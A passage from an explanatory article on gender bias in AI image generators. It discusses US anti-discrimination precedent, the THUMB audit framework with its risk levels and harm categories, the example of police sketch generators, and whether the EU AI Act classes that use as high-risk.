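A woman who sees only men when she asks a generator for "a surgeon" can't bring a claim like Mobley's, because she hasn't applied for anything. The federal law against discrimination in public accommodations, such as hotels and restaurants, doesn't cover sex. Some state laws do, but a user would still have to show that a skewed set of pictures amounted to unequal treatment.

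Pictures can have legal consequences when someone uses them in an activity the law already regulates. Title VII bars employers from publishing job advertisements that indicate a preference for one sex. A housing case shows how pictures alone might indicate such a preference. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), a federal appeals court allowed Black readers to sue over years of property advertisements in which the models were almost all white. The court reasoned that readers could take the models' race as a sign of who was welcome.

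That case is the closest US precedent for treating a skewed set of pictures as evidence of discrimination. But it concerned race and a different law, so it doesn't settle what would happen to an employer that illustrated its engineering job ads only with generated images of men. The employer or publisher would be a more likely target than the maker of the generator, since they chose the pictures and used them to advertise a real job.

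### Matching the audit to the use

The AI Act's rules depend heavily on how people use a system, and Luna and colleagues want audits of image generators to take use into account too. Their framework, THUMB, starts with a "use-case profile", which describes how someone will use the pictures and assigns that use to one of the Act's risk levels. They exclude banned uses and give one example for each of the other levels.

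| Risk level | Example | Recommended audit |
|---|---|---|
| High | Police sketches of suspects | All three kinds of measurement, repeated with different seeds and wordings, with full records of the settings and the labelling software's known faults |
| Limited | Pictures for media and health campaigns | Gender counts first, then tests for stereotyped associations, sexualised pictures and failure to follow the prompt |
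| Minimal | Classroom illustrations and games | A light check of gender counts, with other tests where there is a particular concern |

The three kinds of measurement are gender prediction, which labels the people in the pictures by gender and counts them; embedding similarity, which compares the pictures' numerical representations; and downstream tasks, which measure what happens when people or other software use the pictures, such as whether a safety filter flags more pictures of women than of men as sexual.

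Luna and colleagues also divide harm into five categories. Representational harm concerns who appears in the pictures, and stereotyping harm the roles and traits they are shown with. Dignitary harm comes from degrading or sexualised pictures, and quality-of-service harm from a generator that works worse for one gender. The fifth category, downstream allocative impact, covers cases where pictures could influence a decision about someone, or beliefs about who belongs in a role.

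The auditor records all this on a "THUMB card". The card for police sketches describes a scenario in which an investigator types a witness's account into a generator, with a prompt such as "Provide the sketch of a person robbed me". It lists possible harms to investigate. The generator may draw a man whenever the witness hasn't mentioned gender, give men more aggressive poses and women more revealing clothes, or follow the description less closely when the suspect is a woman. Developers at a 2022 programming competition built a police sketch generator called Forensic Sketch AIrtist, and experts warned that it could worsen bias in witness descriptions.

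The auditor would first count the women and men drawn from prompts that don't state a gender, then check whether the generator associates crime with men in ways that the count misses. The auditor would then give the generator matching descriptions of female and male suspects and compare how well the sketches follow them. The card calls for sensitivity checks because changing one word can reverse a result, as happened with the hospital portraits.

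The card suggests comparing the gender count with either an even split or real-world proportions, but neither is a good standard for a sketch. Suppose 100 witnesses describe a robber without mentioning gender, and 85 of the robbers were men. A generator that always draws a man would be right 85% of the time but wrong about every woman. One that draws women half the time would be wrong more often overall. A better tool would prompt the witness for the robber's gender, or notify the investigator that the description doesn't specify it.

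Unlike an ordinary prompt, this use also has a correct answer, because the sketch is supposed to resemble a particular person. An auditor could show volunteers a photo of someone, have them describe the person from memory, and generate a sketch from the description. Other volunteers would then try to pick that person out of a set of photos. The auditor could compare the error rates for sketches of women and of men, much as in an audit of face recognition.

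Luna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in a complete audit. The framework also doesn't specify how bad a result must be to fail. They cite the international standard for auditing management systems, which defines an audit as a comparison of evidence with criteria set beforehand, and note that the risk level isn't a criterion. The organisation using the card must take one from its own policies or applicable law.

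The Act's text only weakly supports classifying police sketches as high-risk. Luna and colleagues point out that law enforcement appears in Annex III, and that biased sketches could lead to profiling or misidentification. But the annex covers only some police uses of AI, and drawing a face from a description isn't one of them. Its law enforcement section lists tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim or of offending, lie detectors, tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, and tools that profile people during an investigation.

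A lawyer could try to classify generating a sketch from a witness's description as profiling, but the EU AI Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, where it means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour. A sketch records what a witness says someone looked like. It doesn't evaluate the witness's reliability either, although a realistic picture might make a vague memory seem more certain than it is. The European Commission can add uses to the Act's high-risk annex if they pose a risk comparable to those already listed, and the case for adding this one seems reasonable.

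The Act would apply more clearly if police ran the generated image through a face recognition database. The search system would count as high-risk even if the generator did not, and at least two people would normally have to verify a match before anyone acted on it. They could confirm that the person in the database looked like the generated image, but not that the image showed the right person.
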